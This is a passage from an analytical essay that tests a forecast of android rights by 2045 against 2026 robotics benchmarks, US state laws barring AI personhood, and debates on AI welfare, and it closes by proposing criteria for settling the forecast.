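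Both men compared robot marriage with earlier reforms. Cheok cited the end of American bans on interracial marriage, as well as same-sex marriage, which he said people had thought outrageous 35 years before. These examples show that marriage law can change quickly. But unlike a robot spouse, the people in those couples were adults who could consent and whom the law already recognised as persons.

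Levy seems to have seen the difficulty, since Big Think reports that he included consent among his criteria for robots to marry humans. But he also expected robots to be loving and uncomplaining, and jealous or angry only when their partners wanted them to be. It is hard to see how a robot designed to suit its buyer could freely consent to marry that buyer.

Oliver Bendel, a professor in Switzerland who works on machine ethics, was more doubtful. He told Quartz that marriage is a contract between human beings that regulates their rights and duties, including the care of children, and that he did not really believe robots would ever have real rights or duties. He conceded that public pressure alone could make human–robot marriage legal by 2050, though governments might instead ban sexual relationships with robots as they became more realistic. A law passed under such pressure would mainly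 give a right to the human partner. It would not let the robot own the couple's house or let two androids marry each other.

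## How the forecast compares with events up to December 2026

Hanson's earliest date is 2029, so none of his dates had arrived by December 2026. Trends in AI, robotics and law can still be compared with his forecast. In late 2026, AI and robots were improving quickly, while American state legislatures were passing laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person.

### 2029: the intelligence of a one-year-old

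Hanson expected AI to match the general intelligence of a one-year-old by 2029. AI passed that mark long ago on most mental tasks. Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. AI's results on physical tasks are much more mixed.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

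OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

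One-year-olds couldn't load a dishwasher either and would do far worse on the abacus, but many can drop a sock into a basket. Whether AI has reached Hanson's mark depends on which tasks a judge picks and how much each one counts, and none of the press reports on his paper mentions a test.

We can learn more about Hanson's forecast from how AI has developed than from the date he chose. Hanson believed that a humanlike body would let a machine learn as babies do. The strongest models instead learned from text first and were given robot bodies afterwards. If Hanson was right that a mind needs something like a childhood, these models have not had one, and their mathematical skill is poor evidence that an awakening is near. If he was wrong, there is less reason to expect the first conscious machines to be androids.

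### 2031 and 2035: robots at work

Hanson forecast that AI would be able to join the military and the emergency services by 2031. In a loose sense, this was true before he wrote it, because the US military was already using AI to analyse drone footage in 2017. If "join" means serving as a soldier or firefighter does, a robot would have to cross rubble, carry injured people and cope with situations nobody had rehearsed, which is much more demanding than the factory work humanoids did in 2026.

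On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

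DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it had counted. If there were 25, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 80% to almost 100%. If there were 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%. DeepMind also did not say how long the trial lasted or whether the robots kept up with the line, and it called the work a proof of concept. Boston Dynamics (2026) had announced a similar plan in January, to put DeepMind's models into its Atlas humanoids for industrial work, starting with the car industry.

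Hanson's step for 2035 is far more ambitious, since androids would by then surpass humans at nearly everything. Recent progress makes this less absurd than it looked in 2018. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tests. In August 2026 the best system could do a quarter of the tasks in at least four out of five attempts. By November the best system could do 43%. The previous rise, from 17% to a quarter, had taken a year. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

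Tests on real machines show similar gains. The robotics company XDOF gives AI models 16 tasks on a two-armed robot and repeats each one 30 times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for a model from two months earlier. Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

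The creator of a test for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple hands and cameras could do. He had assumed that robots would need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots learned to do both using only cameras, after people demonstrated the tasks by remote control.

Nine years of progress at the recent rate would probably be enough to meet Hanson's timeline, but three fast months are weak evidence about the next nine years. Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. By August 2026 Anthropic had reported that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to move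 the body.

Apollo, Atlas and the robot in the simulation aren't really androids. They have arms and legs, but nobody would mistake one for a person, and a carmaker doesn't need a robot with a humanlike face like Sophia's. The part of these robots that might someday count as a mind is a language model that also writes code and answers questions on ordinary computers. A dispute over machine rights may therefore begin with software that has no body, which is also how lawmakers have approached the issue.

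### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho was the first state to bar AI from personhood. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March 2022. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood", but companies and municipalities keep theirs. The law professor Liebman recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

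Utah's law is stricter. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Its definition of personhood covers the rights and obligations of companies as well as individuals, so it appears to rule out even the limited "electronic person" status that the European Parliament once suggested.

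In April 2026 Tennessee changed its definition of a person to exclude AI, software and "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, which lists one vote of 93 to 2. The law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person".

Sources disagree about whether North Dakota bars AI from legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts it among the states that do, but Liebman found that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person". Liebman cites the wording of the statute, so his account is safer to rely on.

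Most of the other measures were still proposals at the last point for which their progress is known:

| State | Stage | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | No personhood |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | No public body may grant or recognise personhood |
| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | Not a "person" in state law |
| Oklahoma | Bill passed the House in March 2026 | No personhood |
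| Ohio | Bill in a House committee in April 2026 | No personhood, marriage, property or company office |
| Missouri | Bill cleared two House committees | No personhood |
| Kentucky | Representative proposed a bill in September 2026 | Not a person, and no shield from criminal liability |

Legislators in Washington and South Carolina have also introduced bills. The information on Missouri comes from LexBlog, and the information on Ohio comes from the Ohio House of Representatives.

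Ohio's H.B. 469 comes closest to addressing Hanson's forecast directly. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and bar them from owning any property or marrying a human or another AI. It would therefore explicitly rule out two of the three rights listed by The Independent, and an android that isn't a legal person could hardly register for the third, voting. The bill's definition of AI expressly includes artificial superintelligence, and the law would class an android as nonsentient even if it became sentient.

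The sponsors' main worry is usually who pays or goes to prison when a machine does harm. Thad Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, told News From The States that courts must be able to hold a human responsible and "not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also argued that only humans bear the image of God. Tennessee's sponsors pointed to robots that companies had named chief executive and chatbots that people had tried to enter as candidates for office, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Oklahoma's Cody Maynard mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions and said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

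Liebman found that supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws shared a conservative political and religious outlook. Support for such laws has since spread beyond conservatives. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, who proposed the Kentucky bill, is a Democrat. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2.

### Suppression before rights, or simply refusal

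Hanson predicted that lawmakers would try "legal and ethical suppression" before androids won their rights, so a believer in the forecast can treat these laws as a sign that it is on course. Liebman gives this reading some support by calling legislative backlash against wider personhood "virtually inevitable". There is also a precedent in the United States, where about 30 states banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions before the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015.

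The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee match the forecast only loosely. Hanson predicted suppression of "machine emotional maturity", which means limits on what robots could become. These laws limit only robots' legal status, so a company in Utah may still build robots as emotional as it can make them. Legislators were not reacting to demands from robots either. The Regulatory Review reports that Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and that its list of excluded things included weather and atmospheric gases as well as AI.

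The state laws against AI personhood can also be read as evidence against the 2045 date. Hanson expected the United States to be the first country to grant androids full rights. State legislatures make most of the law on marriage and land there, and those that have voted on AI personhood have rejected it by large margins. A future rights movement would have to overturn these laws.

The Regulatory Review goes too far in describing the question as permanently closed. None of the laws has an expiry date, but a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and 19 years remain before 2045. The article also proposes ways to make the laws easier to reverse. A law could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or they could be required to review it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

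Both readings give the laws too much weight, because legislators might well have passed them whether or not androids will have rights in 2045. Suppose such laws had a 60% chance of passing by now if the forecast will come true, and an 80% chance if it won't. Someone who initially gave the forecast a 17% chance, the figure from the earlier five-step illustration, should then lower that to about 13%. The 60% and 80% are invented, but similar figures would also change the estimate only slightly.

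The laws have also met some opposition. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued Utah. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the statute vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026. A victory might remove Utah's ban, but it would not give an AI any rights.

At least one large developer is also concerned about AI welfare. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 the company's researchers reported structures inside the model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, though they cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

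Other researchers want to prevent AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting it to the most advanced systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Hoel and Aguirre think current systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how engineers build them, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness. They also argue that a conscious AI might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, because AI systems increasingly work as swarms. This is a serious difficulty for Hanson's forecast, because if one model controls a thousand robots, it isn't clear whether there are a thousand candidates for rights or one.

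### Other forecasts

A paper that the British government commissioned in 2006 raised the possibility of robot rights by 2056, 11 years after Hanson's date. More recent forecasts have dealt with consciousness. In a survey of 582 AI researchers that The Regulatory Review cites, the median respondent gave AI a 25 to 30% chance of having some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

That is high enough to make Hanson's awakening a serious possibility, and the chance by 2045 would presumably be higher. But the researchers were not forecasting rights, and inner experience is a much weaker condition than the one Hanson described. A fish, for example, may well have some inner experience without making any demands. The survey therefore supports part of one step in his argument, but not the political steps.

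### How to settle the 2045 claim

Press accounts of the forecast are too loose to settle a bet. The Independent alone allows two deadlines, since the "30 years" in its opening would run to 2048. The following criteria use the strongest version, in which the United States grants full rights:

1. The deadline is the end of 31 December 2045.
2. An android is a robot with a humanlike body that AI controls, without a human directing it from elsewhere.
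3. Androids as a class can marry, own land in their own names and vote in general elections throughout the United States, on the same terms as human citizens.
4. The evidence is a statute in force or a final court judgment. Bills, proclamations and honorary citizenships don't count.
5. At least one android has lawfully used each of the three rights.

The last two conditions exclude a repeat of Sophia's Saudi citizenship. The third condition excludes land that a company owns, even if an AI runs it. It also excludes a marriage law that protects only the human partner, and a vote that an android casts because of a clerk's mistake.

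A second question could be whether any United Nations member state has given androids at least one of the three rights by the same date. This weaker version of the forecast is much more likely to come true, because a single government could grant a right for publicity, and that would still count if the right was real. A yes to the second question should not count as a yes to the first.

If Congress gave rights to all AI systems, with or without bodies, the forecast would be correct because androids would have those rights too. But a single vote shared by identical copies would not meet the third condition.
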